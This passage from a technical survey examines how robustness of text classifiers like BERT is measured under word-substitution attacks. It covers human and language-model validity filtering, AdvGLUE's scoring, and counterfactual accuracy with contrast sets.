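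All of these studies examined successful attacks, and selecting for success raises the share of edits that change the correct label. Suppose that 5% of all candidate edits change the correct label, and that the classifier changes its prediction on 90% of those and on 10% of the rest. The classifier would then change its prediction on 14% of all edits ($0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1$), and the correct label would have changed in about a third of those. By contrast, the crowd workers who checked questions for Huang and colleagues saw edits that had not been selected for fooling a model.

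The table collects the results for TextFooler.

| Researchers | What people judged | Edited texts | Unedited texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Positive or negative | 85.9% original label | 88.8% |
| Raman and colleagues | Yes or no, from a passage | 74% original label | 85% |
| Asthana and colleagues, SST-2 | Sentiment from 1 to 5 | 43% original label | not rated |
| Morris and colleagues | Same meaning, from 1 to 5 | average of 3.28 | no control |
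| Zhou and colleagues | Same meaning, whole text | 18% of successes | no control |
| Hauser and colleagues | Same meaning, one replacement | 24% of replacements | no control |
| Morris and colleagues | Real or computer-altered | 57.0% called altered | 18.6% |

Only the first two rows measure how much more often people reject the original label after the edit, which is what matters for exact-match accuracy. For TextFooler, the increase is about 3 percentage points on short reviews and 11 on BoolQ.

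### How antonyms and wrong senses pass the filters

Most word-level attacks use an automatic similarity test, but the edits below passed such a test and changed the classifier's prediction. The second column shows the original words and the third shows their replacements.

| Attack | Original | Edited | Printed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | the greatest movie ever | the worst movie ever | Zhou and colleagues |
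| TextFooler | hardly memorable | just memorable | Morris and colleagues |
| BAE | never manages | still manages | Asthana and colleagues |
| BAE | sure to please | sure to deter | Asthana and colleagues |
| PWWS | the lower depths | the humbled depths | Zhou and colleagues |
| TextFooler | some clever bits | some clever smithereens | Morris and colleagues |

The first four edits reverse the meaning of the phrase. TextFooler's word vectors are supposed to prevent this by keeping antonyms apart, but the method that adjusts the vectors relies on lists of known synonyms and antonyms, so opposites missing from the lists can stay close together. TextFooler's minimum similarity of 0.5 also admits words that are only loosely related.

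BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE find substitutes with a masked language model, a model trained to fill in missing words, instead of looking up synonyms. They hide a word, and the model proposes words that fit the sentence, whether or not they mean the same as the hidden word. Zhou and colleagues give the example "I [MASK] this movie", where "like" and "hate" both fit.

The last two edits in the table use the wrong sense of a word. To lower someone can mean to humble them, but the review is describing depths that are low. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by sense, but doesn't reliably pick the sense that fits. Hauser and colleagues measured the effect by having workers rate word pairs both alone and in the surrounding text. PWWS's pairs averaged 3.83 out of 7 alone but 2.70 in context, while TextFooler's average fell less, from 3.88 to 3.47. TextFooler has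 a related weakness because it uses a single vector for all of a word's senses, so "bits" can end up near "smithereens".

Sentence similarity is meant to catch such errors, but a sentence with one word changed still shares all its other words with the original. BAE requires a high sentence similarity (at least 0.936), but Hauser and colleagues' workers gave it the lowest ratings. In Zhou and colleagues' pilot, each of the five attacks had an average similarity between 85.8% and 86.9%, measured with TextFooler's sentence encoder. BAE had the highest average, but people accepted a smaller share of its edits than of any other attack's.

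The search makes label changes more likely because antonyms are very good at lowering the correct label's score. Even if the filter lets through only one antonym among fifty candidates, the attack is likely to choose it. Xu and colleagues had people rate original and attacked reviews, and found that the methods they tested tended to gain success by preserving sentiment less well.

Researchers can raise the thresholds, but this also removes good edits. Morris and colleagues asked workers to rate word pairs and then whole passages at different levels of similarity, and set minimums of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, using a different sentence encoder from TextFooler's. They also added a grammar checker, which had found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's edits. With these changes, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from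 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp, in addition to the fall on MR described earlier. The word threshold caused most of the decline. Without it, the success rate on MR was 52.9% instead of 10.6%, whereas removing only the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%.

Morris and colleagues infer that models are "relatively robust" to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. But Hauser and colleagues point out that the strict similarity thresholds also exclude many lower-similarity replacements that people had accepted. Zhou and colleagues estimate this loss roughly, using GPT-4 to judge meaning. In the pilot, GPT-4's rates were within seven percentage points of the human rates for every attack. Averaged over four attacks on MR, 86.2% of attempts succeeded under the default constraints, and 25.6% both succeeded and preserved the meaning. With a minimum sentence similarity of 0.95, these figures fell to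 4.7% and 3.5%. Most of the remaining successes preserved the meaning, but the stricter threshold had removed about six in seven of the successes that did so under the default constraints. A low success rate under strict thresholds may therefore mean only that the attack has few words left to try.

### Newer attacks

Later attacks have not consistently preserved labels better than earlier ones. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, the four attacks closest to the unedited baseline date from 2018 and 2019, while BERT-Attack, BAE, PSO and CLARE, from 2020 and 2021, all did much worse. A2T is also from 2021, but it uses synonym-based vectors and several constraints, and it had the highest share of valid edits in Zhou and colleagues' pilot. The source of the candidate words seems to matter more than the age of the attack. BAE came last or joint last in readers' judgments in both of those studies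 and in Hauser and colleagues', although the questions put to readers differed. Writing the edits by hand may not solve the problem, since *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) found handwritten edits no better than the best algorithms at preserving sentiment.

The latest of these studies are from 2024, so they don't cover attacks from 2025 and 2026. Newer methods such as SEP-Attack still replace words with supposed synonyms, so they can also change the correct label. The classifiers attacked in the human studies were mostly BERT-sized. Label-changing edits make up a larger share of an attack's successes as classifiers improve, so the rates measured on BERT may be too low for current language models.

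## Human-filtered accuracy

To keep label-changing edits out of a robustness score, researchers can have people read the edited texts and reject the bad ones. The resulting accuracy depends on the question these readers answer, how many of them must agree, and how the researchers score an item whose edit was rejected.

The main example is *Adversarial GLUE* (AdvGLUE), a fixed test set from 2021. AdvGLUE reports how many edits each filter removed, so readers can separate the effect of human judgement from that of the automatic filters.

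### How AdvGLUE selects its examples

GLUE is a collection of English-language tests for language models, and AdvGLUE covers five of its tasks. In SST-2, the model decides whether a film-review extract is positive or negative. In QQP, it decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The other three are inference tasks. In MNLI and RTE, the model decides whether one text follows from another, and in QNLI, whether a text answers a question.

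The developers used 14 attack methods. Five of them change individual words: TextFooler, BERT-Attack, PSO, TextBugger (which misspells words) and CompAttack (which combines several kinds of change). Five more rephrase whole sentences or add distracting text, such as "and true is true". The last four are collections of test items that people wrote or generated from templates.

The automatic attacks need models to attack, and the developers chose BERT, RoBERTa, and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. A word-level edit that fools one of these source models must pass four checks:

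1. It must also fool the other two source models.
2. It must change no more than 15% of the words.
3. Five crowd workers label the edited text, and at least four must choose the same label.
4. That label must be the original one.

About 100 workers per task took a qualification test of 20 unedited examples, and only those who labelled at least 85% correctly could continue. The number who qualified ranged from 33 on MNLI to 70 on SST-2.

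Distracting additions and human-written items skip these checks because the developers consider them valid by construction or already verified. They make up 1,760 of the 4,978 test examples, or 35%. TextBugger's misspellings account for another 933. About a quarter of the examples (1,251) come from TextFooler, BERT-Attack and PSO, the attacks that only replace words with other words. The overall AdvGLUE score therefore mostly measures resistance to other kinds of attack.

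### What each filter removed

The paper's abstract states that around 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) repeats this claim. However, the developers' breakdown shows that no human read most of these examples. The table gives averages for the five word-level attacks, with the last column calculated from the others.

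| Task | Failed to fool all source models | Changed too many words | Rejected by people | Survived | Share of the texts people saw that they rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5% | 16.0% | 12.0% | 10.4% | 53% |
| MNLI | 41.4% | 39.4% | 13.6% | 5.6% | 71% |
| RTE | 56.0% | 21.4% | 13.1% | 9.5% | 58% |
| QNLI | 63.6% | 18.6% | 12.5% | 5.4% | 70% |
| QQP | 50.7% | 34.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% | 68% |

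The automatic filters removed 77% to 85% of successful edits, and people removed only 10% to 14%. In most of these human rejections, the workers disagreed with one another. They agreed on a new label for only 3% to 6% of all successful edits. An edit that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may be a good paraphrase, so failing the transfer check does not show whether the edit is valid.

People did reject more than half of the texts they saw, but some unedited texts would also fail their test. The developers had qualified workers label 100 unedited examples per task. The majority vote matched the dataset's label on 95% of the SST-2 examples and 85% of the MNLI ones, so at least 5% and 15% of unedited texts would have failed. The requirement for four votes raises these rates. If each worker independently gives the dataset's label with probability $p$, the chance that at least four of five do so is

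$$5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

Individual workers matched the label on 89.2% of unedited SST-2 examples and 80.4% of unedited MNLI examples. With these values of $p$, about 91% and 75% of unedited texts would pass, so the human checks might reject a quarter of unedited MNLI texts.

Attacks with similar totals can also differ in how often people reject their edits. On SST-2, the four checks together removed 90.6% of TextFooler's edits and 90.0% of TextBugger's misspellings, but people rejected 63% of the TextFooler edits they saw and only 22% of the misspellings. The totals are similar because the automatic filters removed more of the misspellings before anyone read them.

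### Agreement among the annotators

The developers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often pairs of annotators agree with how often they would agree by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the observed share of agreeing pairs and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

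| Task | Unedited texts | Edited texts before human filtering | Edited texts after human filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| MNLI | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| RTE | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| QNLI | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| QQP | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

Some of the increase after filtering is automatic, because the filter removes every text on which fewer than four workers agree. If four workers choose one label and the fifth another, six of the ten possible pairs agree. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 0.5, so a set of only such texts would have a kappa of 0.2. SST-2's value of 0.52 implies that workers were unanimous on roughly 40% of the surviving texts and split four to one on the other 60%. So even after filtering, people agreed less on these reviews than on ordinary ones.

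The developers also report a "human accuracy" of 85% to 92% on the filtered examples. They calculated it by comparing one randomly chosen annotator's label with the majority label of all five. The filter requires at least four of the five to match the majority, so the expected result cannot be lower than 80%. Human accuracy therefore reflects how strict the filter was and doesn't measure how well new readers would do on the same texts.

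### Three ways to treat a rejected example

As before, the classifier gets $C$ of $n$ texts right before the attack, and the attack succeeds on $S$ of those. People then reject $R$ of the successful edits, leaving $V = S - R$ valid ones. A researcher can treat the rejected examples in three ways.

**Drop the item.** The text leaves the test set altogether, as if the researcher had never selected it:

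$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C - S}{n - R}$$

**Count it as withstood.** The text stays in the test set, and the classifier gets credit for it because the attack failed to produce a valid edit:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C - S + R}{n} = \frac{C - V}{n}$$

**Score only the surviving adversarial examples.** The test set consists of the $V$ valid edits and nothing else. For a classifier $g$, with edited texts $x'_j$ and original labels $y_j$,

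$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \mathbf{1}\left[g(x'_j) = y_j\right]$$

The last formula gives zero for the classifier that the attack originally fooled, because that classifier got every surviving example wrong. The formula is therefore useful only for testing other classifiers. Its result is not comparable with accuracy under attack, which also covers the texts on which the attack failed.

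AdvGLUE compares attacks by a "curated" success rate, $V/C$, which counts every rejected edit as an attack the model withstood. It compares models only on the examples that were not rejected. Zhou and colleagues also use $V/C$ for their revised success rate. Dropping the rejected edits instead would give a higher rate, $V/(C-R)$.

Counting an edit as withstood makes sense if it reversed the true label in a two-label task, since the classifier's new prediction is then correct. This is harder to justify if the edit only made the text unclear, because no prediction is then correct, so dropping the item seems fairer.

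Neither treatment accounts for the fact that a live attack stops at its first success. If the program had been able to check edits with readers during the attack, it could have continued after a rejection and perhaps found a valid edit. Counting all rejected edits as withstood assumes that these further searches would always fail, while the ordinary formula for accuracy under attack, $(C-S)/n$, assumes that they would always succeed. Dropping the items gives a figure between the two, since it in effect assumes that they would have turned out like the rest of the test set.

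Another problem with the curated success rate is that it also counts edits that failed the automatic checks as ones the model withstood. On SST-2, TextFooler's rate falls from 95.4% to 9.0%, but most of the removed edits had fooled the model under attack and failed the checks only because they didn't fool the other source models. If people had rejected 63% of all successful edits, as they did with the ones they saw, the rate would have been about 35%. The true figure may be somewhat lower, since people would probably have rejected more of the edits that changed over 15% of the words.

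### The original model scores

The table shows the scores the developers reported in 2021. The AdvGLUE average covers all five tasks and all kinds of attack, while the last column covers only the surviving TextFooler examples.

| Model | GLUE average | AdvGLUE average | TextFooler examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (large) | 85.8 | 33.7 | 42.0 |
| ELECTRA (large) | 93.2 | 41.7 | 43.1 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 91.4 | 50.2 | 56.5 |
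| T5 (large) | 90.4 | 56.8 | 60.0 |
| ALBERT (XXlarge) | 91.9 | 59.2 | 66.7 |
| DeBERTa (large) | 92.7 | 60.9 | 65.1 |

Training methods intended to improve robustness had mixed results. One of them, SMART, raised RoBERTa's average from 50.2 to 53.7 but lowered BERT's from 33.7 to 30.3.

All these models are small by current standards, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Cao and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which ChatGPT was the most robust of several models on AdvGLUE and ANLI, a set of human-written inference problems.

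### Selection effects

BERT scored 33.0% on the SST-2 part of AdvGLUE, where guessing would give about 50%. The automatic attacks contributed only examples that had fooled a differently trained copy of BERT and both RoBERTa-based source models, so a model that makes similar mistakes is bound to do badly. The low score therefore doesn't mean that BERT is worse than guessing on edited reviews in general.

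Keeping only the edits that fool all the source models can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 valid edits, and 100 of them fool all the source models. Classifier A misclassifies 200 of the 1,000, including 80 of those 100. Classifier B misclassifies 300, including 40 of the 100. On the full set, A scores 80% and B scores 70%. On the selected 100, A scores 20% and B scores 60%, because B shares fewer mistakes with the source models.

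The developers acknowledge the concern that a model could top the ranking by making different errors. They reply that ELECTRA scored lower than RoBERTa on average, even though RoBERTa was a source model. They take this to suggest that the examples exploit weaknesses common to many models. But ELECTRA's low average comes from two inference tasks, MNLI and RTE. The two models were level on SST-2, and ELECTRA did better on QNLI and QQP. The examples clearly transfer to other models, but this is weak evidence that they rank those models fairly.

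The transfer check also removes weaknesses that only one model has, even though an attacker with access to that model could exploit them just as easily as shared ones.

The consensus rule excludes texts that are difficult but have a defensible label. If only three of five readers call a dry, ironic review negative, the review does not enter the test set, even though a classifier that disagrees with the majority may be wrong. Users write many such reviews. Removing them makes the reference labels more reliable, but it also makes the test set easier for people than the texts a classifier would process in use. If these texts are also harder for classifiers, the rule raises their scores.

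The limit on changed words affects short texts most. An attack can change at most two words in a 19-word review, the average length in SST-2, and none in a text of six words or fewer. It can change many more words in a long passage and stay within the limit. The limit is also a poor guide to validity, since replacing one word can reverse a review's sentiment.

#### Ageing

A fixed test set reflects the weaknesses of the models that existed when researchers built it. Cao and colleagues argue that newer models may be immune to some of the old examples, so a higher score could come from a change in the kinds of mistakes models make as well as from greater robustness. They propose repeating the whole procedure whenever a new model, dataset or attack appears.

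They tried this procedure on Tibetan, for which no such benchmark existed. Three attacks edited news titles and sentiment examples to fool classifiers based on a Tibetan version of BERT. An automatic filter removed any text whose edit distance, the number of single-character changes, was more than 10% of its length. Three annotators then compared each remaining text with its original and rated how acceptable the change was from 1 to 5. A text entered the benchmark only if all three gave it a 4 or 5.

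This rule is stricter than AdvGLUE's in requiring unanimity, but the annotators rated similarity in appearance or meaning instead of choosing a label. They could therefore reject an edit that changed the meaning but left the label correct, or accept one that looked almost identical to the original but had a different meaning. The three sizes of CINO, a multilingual model, scored 56.1%, 55.7% and 57.3% on the finished set, so the larger models had almost no advantage.

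Test sets also become less reliable when their contents end up in training data. The AdvGLUE developers keep the test set private and score models on a server, but they released 738 other examples as a development set. The original texts for the automatic attacks come from GLUE's development sets, whose texts and labels are public. Because the human filter keeps only edits that leave the label unchanged, a model that recognised a review and remembered its label would get the edited version right without taking the changed words into account.

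### Language models as annotators

A live attack creates new texts for each classifier, and people cannot easily check them, so several teams have used language models to judge whether the edits are valid.

Zhou and colleagues trained a model to judge how well an edit preserves a text's meaning. They first ran TextFooler, BERT-Attack and PWWS against BERT on 15,300 texts from five datasets, and the attacks succeeded on about 13,800. They then gave GPT-4 each edited text next to its original, with the changed words marked, and had it rate from 1 to 5 how well the edit had preserved the meaning and explain each rating. Finally, they trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on about 12,000 of these examples. The trained model writes an explanation before giving its score, and it needs little enough compute to run on every edit that an attack considers.

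GPT-4's ratings were within one point of human ratings 99% of the time, but even two judges that always agreed to within one point could lead to attack success rates that differ by a factor of about four. Against BERT on AG News, a dataset of news items in four topics, TextFooler had an original success rate of 93.3%. The rate fell to 23.3% when an edit needed a score of at least 2 from the trained judge to count as valid, and to 5.9% when it needed at least 3.

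In the pilot study, GPT-4's totals were close to the human totals, but GPT-4 and the human raters may still have disagreed about individual texts. The trained judge learned only from GPT-4's ratings, so it probably repeats some of GPT-4's mistakes. The judge is also too strict for deciding whether a label is still correct, because it measures changes in meaning.

#### Asking for a label

In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose a label for each edited text, which is closer to what human-filtered accuracy requires. LBA is a word-replacement attack on classifiers that return a label but no confidence scores. The table compares GPT-4o's labels for texts that LBA edited to fool BERT with its labels for unedited texts. The last column is calculated with the formula for label reversals used earlier for human readers.

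| Dataset | Original label, unedited | Original label, edited | Estimated reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 91.5% | 66.2% | 30% |
| IMDB | 93.3% | 91.9% | 2% |

By this estimate, LBA reversed the label of nearly a third of the short reviews but hardly any of the long ones. However, if the edits cause GPT-4o to mislabel some reviews, some of the apparent reversals on MR are GPT-4o's errors.

Guo and colleagues also asked ten volunteers to label edited reviews, using 50 original texts per dataset. For LBA, the volunteers gave the original label to 70.4% of the MR reviews and 90.6% of the IMDB reviews, close to GPT-4o's figures. However, the volunteers' edits came from attacks allowed 100 queries on MR and 700 on IMDB, while the edits given to GPT-4o came from attacks limited to 50 and 400. LBA changes fewer words when it can make more queries, so the volunteers probably read better edits.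 Still, in both evaluations, LBA preserved labels best of the five attacks and HLA, an older attack, did worst.

#### Judges and people compared directly

In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used five language models to rewrite texts so that the correct label would change, then had 15 models judge whether it had. For comparison, 90 native English speakers labelled a sample of 45 texts for each combination of rewriting model and dataset.

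The judges that most often came closest to the human annotators were from a different model family than the rewriting model and had not been trained on the dataset. Even the best judges' estimates of the share of labels that had changed differed from the human estimate by 22.8 percentage points on average. Some of this gap may be due to chance, because a percentage based on 45 texts has a margin of error of up to about 15 points. The annotators also agreed only moderately with each other, with a pairwise kappa of 0.55.

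The judges erred in different directions on different tasks, so a researcher can't correct a judge's figures by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. On SNLI, an inference dataset, people found that the label had changed in every sampled text, while the judges missed many of the changes. On SST-2, most judges counted too many changes. For one set of reviews rewritten by a small Qwen model, people counted 62% as changed and the seven judges between 84% and 88%. (The paper describes its table as the judges' figures minus the human ones, but that would put some judges above 100%, so the table must show the human figures minus the judges'.)

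BERT and RoBERTa models trained on a dataset generally classified its original texts most accurately, but as judges they were often among the furthest from the human results. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on the dataset biases these models. Such a model may have learned to associate certain words with a label and may still rely on them after an edit changes the meaning.

#### An audit of accepted edits

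*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a system that looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, such as treating any sentence with "never" as a contradiction. GPT-4o edits a text to remove the suspicious pattern while trying to keep the label correct. A judge from a different model family, Qwen3-32B, then checks the label. If the judge rejects the edit, GPT-4o tries again with its feedback.

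Ravuru and Srivastava chose Qwen3-32B as the judge after testing six models on 1,350 inference problems on which people often disagree. It matched the human majority in 80.3% of cases, accepting 72.7% of correct labels and rejecting 84.1% of wrong ones. One graduate-level reviewer then checked 100 edits that the judge had accepted. The label was still correct in 94 of them (45 of 50 inference problems and 49 of 50 online comments), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 87% to 98%. Most failures were subtle, such as a rewording that weakened "never" to "rarely".

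This audit shows that few invalid edits passed the filter, but it does not measure how many valid ones the judge rejected. On the difficult problems, the judge rejected more than a quarter of correct labels. If it did the same with word-level attacks, its filter would remove hard but valid texts, much as the consensus rule does.

The 94% also depends on what share of the edits were valid before filtering. GPT-4o's edits were meant to preserve the label, so most were probably valid. An attack is designed only to change the prediction, so a much smaller share of its successful edits may be valid. At the judge's error rates on the difficult problems, 98% of accepted edits would be valid if 90% were valid before filtering, but only 53% would be if 20% were valid before filtering. These error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary texts, but the example shows why researchers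 need to audit a judge separately for each attack.

### When judge and classifier share blind spots

The most serious problem arises when the judge makes the same mistakes as the classifier under attack. In the extreme case, a researcher uses one model for both roles. Every successful edit changes the model's prediction, so when the model acts as judge, it gives the edited text the same new label and rejects the edit as invalid. The attack's filtered success rate is then zero, no matter how easy the model is to fool.

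With two different models, the result depends on how far their errors overlap. As before, let $V$ be the number of successful edits that people would accept and $R$ the number they would reject. Let $s$ be the share of the valid edits that the judge wrongly rejects, and $t$ the share of the invalid ones that it wrongly accepts. If the researcher counts rejected edits as withstood, then

$$\text{measured success rate} = \frac{(1-s)V + tR}{C}$$

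while the true rate is $V/C$.

Suppose a classifier was initially right about 100 texts and the attack changed its prediction on 60 of them, with 30 valid edits and 30 invalid ones. The true success rate is 30%. A judge that wrongly rejects 10% of valid edits and wrongly accepts 10% of invalid ones would accept 27 valid and 3 invalid edits, which also gives 30%. But a judge that shares many of the classifier's weaknesses might reject 60% of the valid edits while still accepting only 10% of the invalid ones. It would accept 12 valid and 3 invalid edits, so the measured success rate would be 15%, half the true rate, and the classifier would look more robust than it is.

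This can also distort comparisons, because the same judge may share more weaknesses with one classifier than with another. Guo and colleagues attacked a smaller model from the GPT-4o family as well as BERT, and their attack succeeded on 71.7% of the MR reviews they tried. Their published validity figures cover only edits made against BERT. If GPT-4o had also judged the edits that fooled the smaller model, some valid edits might have fooled both models and been excluded from the count. This would have given the smaller model an advantage over BERT unrelated to its robustness.

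A judge can also make a classifier look less robust than it is. If the judge doesn't notice that an edit reversed the text's correct label, the classifier's correct new answer still counts as an error, as it does under exact match.

Choosing a judge from a different model family reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Showing the judge the original next to the edited version, as Zhou and colleagues do, may also help. Comparing two texts is a different task from the classifier's, so the judge and the classifier may be less likely to fail on the same edits.

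A validity judge can agree well with people on ordinary texts and still have the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that language models used to identify harmful answers often performed little better than chance on answers produced by attacks, although earlier tests had shown high agreement with human raters. To check a validity judge for this problem, people would need to read samples of the edits it accepted and of those it rejected, for each classifier in the comparison.

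## Counterfactual accuracy

Instead of discarding edited texts whose correct label has changed, researchers can keep them and give them new labels. Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, call the resulting score counterfactual accuracy. Let $(X, Y)$ be a set of original texts with their labels, and $(X', Y')$ a set of edited texts with labels of their own. For a classifier $f$, ordinary accuracy $A$ and counterfactual accuracy $\tilde{A}$ are

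$$A = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in(X,Y)}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) = y], \qquad \tilde{A} = \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\in(X',Y')}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x') = y']$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set. Exact-match accuracy under attack would compare $f(x')$ with the original label $y$ instead of $y'$.

In one of the paper's examples, "This movie is full of grace" becomes either "full of mistakes", which is negative, or "full of finesse", which is still positive. A classifier has to change its answer for one edit and keep it for the other. If $\delta$ is the share of edited texts whose label changed, $v$ the accuracy on those texts and $u$ the accuracy on the rest, then

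$$\tilde{A} = (1-\delta)\,u + \delta\,v$$

Counterfactual accuracy depends on the share of edits that change the label. A classifier that correctly labels 95% of the edits that keep the label and 70% of those that change it scores 90% if a fifth of the edits change the label, and 70% if all of them do.

Every edit in the best-known hand-edited test set is meant to change the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to turn positive IMDB reviews into negative ones and vice versa. Accuracy on these reviews is $v$ alone. It measures whether a classifier responds to a real change in meaning, but not whether its prediction stays the same when words are replaced with synonyms, because the set contains no edits that leave the label unchanged.

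### Accuracy and consistency

A classifier that labelled every review positive would still get half of a balanced set of edited reviews right. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, use a stricter score that exposes this. A contrast set is a group of edited versions of one test item, written by experts and typically with a different label from the original. The classifier passes only if it gets every text in the group right, including the original. For a pair of one original and one edited text, this contrast consistency is

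$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]\cdot\mathbf{1}[f(x'_i)=y'_i]$$

The classifier that always answers "positive" gets exactly one member of each pair right, so its consistency is zero.

Gardner and colleagues tested BERT on 488 such pairs of IMDB reviews. Its accuracy was 93.8% on original reviews and 84.2% on edited ones. Its consistency was 77.8%, so it got at least one version wrong in 22.2% of the pairs. Its error rates on original and edited reviews, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to almost the same figure, so it can hardly ever have got both versions wrong. In nearly all the failed pairs, then, it got exactly one version right. Since there are only two labels and the edit changes the correct one, BERT must have given both versions in those pairs the same label.

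Consistency also depends on the size of the groups, so a score from groups of six texts is not comparable with one from pairs. For BoolQ, the yes-or-no question dataset, the researchers wrote about five edits per original. RoBERTa got 71.1% of the edited questions right and had a consistency of 59.0%. If its errors were independent, the consistency would be about 16%, so the errors must cluster in certain groups.

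Team members who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on original IMDB reviews and 93.9% on edited ones, so unclear writing doesn't explain BERT's drop of almost ten points. On Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, human scores fell from 95.2 to 88.4, so some of the models' losses there probably come from the edits themselves.

### Other meanings of "counterfactual"

Two neighbouring fields use the word "counterfactual" for tests with a different correct answer. Counterfactual fairness means that a prediction would stay the same if the person concerned belonged to another group. For example, a researcher might change "the doctor ran because he is late" to "the doctor ran because she is late", a swap that Kaushik and colleagues mention from earlier work on gender bias. The right answer is the same for both sentences, so any change in the prediction is a fault.

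A counterfactual explanation is an edit that shows what would have changed a model's mind. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, define it as the text $c$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{c}\ \text{dist}(x, c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(c) = y'$$

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest edit that changes the model's prediction to a chosen label $y'$. The definition doesn't require $y'$ to be the correct label for the edited text. For example, TextFooler's edit of the review about contrived situations changes the prediction to positive, although the review is still negative. Measuring a classifier's accuracy against such labels would be circular, because its own predictions determine which edits qualify.

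### How researchers build a test set

Researchers choose the kinds of edit, produce the edited texts, get them labelled and set some aside for testing.

Kaushik and colleagues let the crowd workers choose their edits. They told the workers to make the opposite label apply, keep the review coherent and change nothing unnecessarily. Some workers replaced an adjective, but others put praise in sarcastic quotation marks, wrote that a fantastic world was "supposed to be" fantastic, or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Many of these edits are outside the search space of a word-level attack.

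Each of 2,500 reviews went to two workers, who spent about five minutes on it and earned 65 cents. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%. For 60 reviews they accepted neither version, which left 2,440 pairs, 488 of them for testing. Two workers with the same review both changed, on average, only 25.5% of the positions that either had changed, so each edited review in the test set is one of many possible versions.

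Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who built a dataset also write the edits, since they know best which abilities it should test. An edit usually took them one to three minutes, so a thousand edits would take 17 to 50 hours. They also advise against looking at a model's predictions while editing, because this would bias the set towards that model's weaknesses, as happened with AdvGLUE.

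Balashankar and colleagues used a text generator, Polyjuice, which accepts an instruction for the type of edit. There are eight types:

- negation, which adds or removes a "not"
- quantifier, which changes an amount
- lexical, which swaps a word
- resemantic, which swaps a phrase
- insert
- delete
- restructure, which changes the sentence structure
- shuffle, which moves phrases around

An automatic generator can't guarantee an edited text's new label, so people labelled 2,000 edited SST-2 texts and 1,911 edited QQP question pairs. Half of the SST-2 texts were available for training, and the other half formed the test set. A language model could label the texts more cheaply, but with the errors already described for automatic judges.

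The labels can be doubtful. In one printed example, "A dog is embraced by the dog" is labelled positive and "A dog is not embraced by the dog" negative, although neither sentence conveys much about a film. Balashankar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate the quality of the annotated edits or study those on which annotators often disagree. Classifiers trained on similar edits later reached error rates near 2%, which suggests that the labels at least follow a regular pattern, though not necessarily one that other readers would share.

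### Shortcuts exposed by hand-edited reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on about 1,700 original reviews, then again on those reviews and their edited versions. The table gives the accuracy of three of the classifiers on original and edited test reviews.

| Classifier | Trained on originals: original reviews | Trained on originals: edited reviews | Trained on both: original reviews | Trained on both: edited reviews |
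|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 80.0% | 51.0% | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Recurrent network | 79.3% | 55.7% | 81.5% | 92.0% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The support vector machine, a linear model that adds up a weight for each word, did no better than guessing on edited reviews. It gave "romantic" a positive weight and "horror" a negative one. These weights help on original reviews, but an editor who reverses the verdict on a horror film leaves the word "horror" in place. Training on more original reviews did not solve the problem. With 19,000 of them, the same model reached 87.8% on original reviews and only 60.9% on edited ones, while BERT reached 93.2% and 88.3%.

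The improvement from training on edited reviews comes partly from learning the editors' habits. BERT could tell original reviews from edited ones 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the edited reviews have recognisable features. When trained only on edited reviews, BERT scored 90.8% on edited test reviews but 80.4% on originals.

Shortcuts reduced accuracy more on SNLI, the inference dataset, in which a classifier decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. After training on 500,000 original pairs, BERT classified 90.4% of original pairs correctly, 74.3% of pairs with an edited hypothesis and 54.3% of pairs with an edited premise. A recurrent network given only the hypotheses classified 69.0% of the original pairs correctly, because the wording of a hypothesis often indicates the label. When workers changed the premise so that a different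 label applied, the unchanged hypothesis still suggested the old one, and the network's accuracy fell to 15.4%, well below chance. These results help to explain why BERT did worst on pairs with an edited premise.

### Familiar and unfamiliar edits

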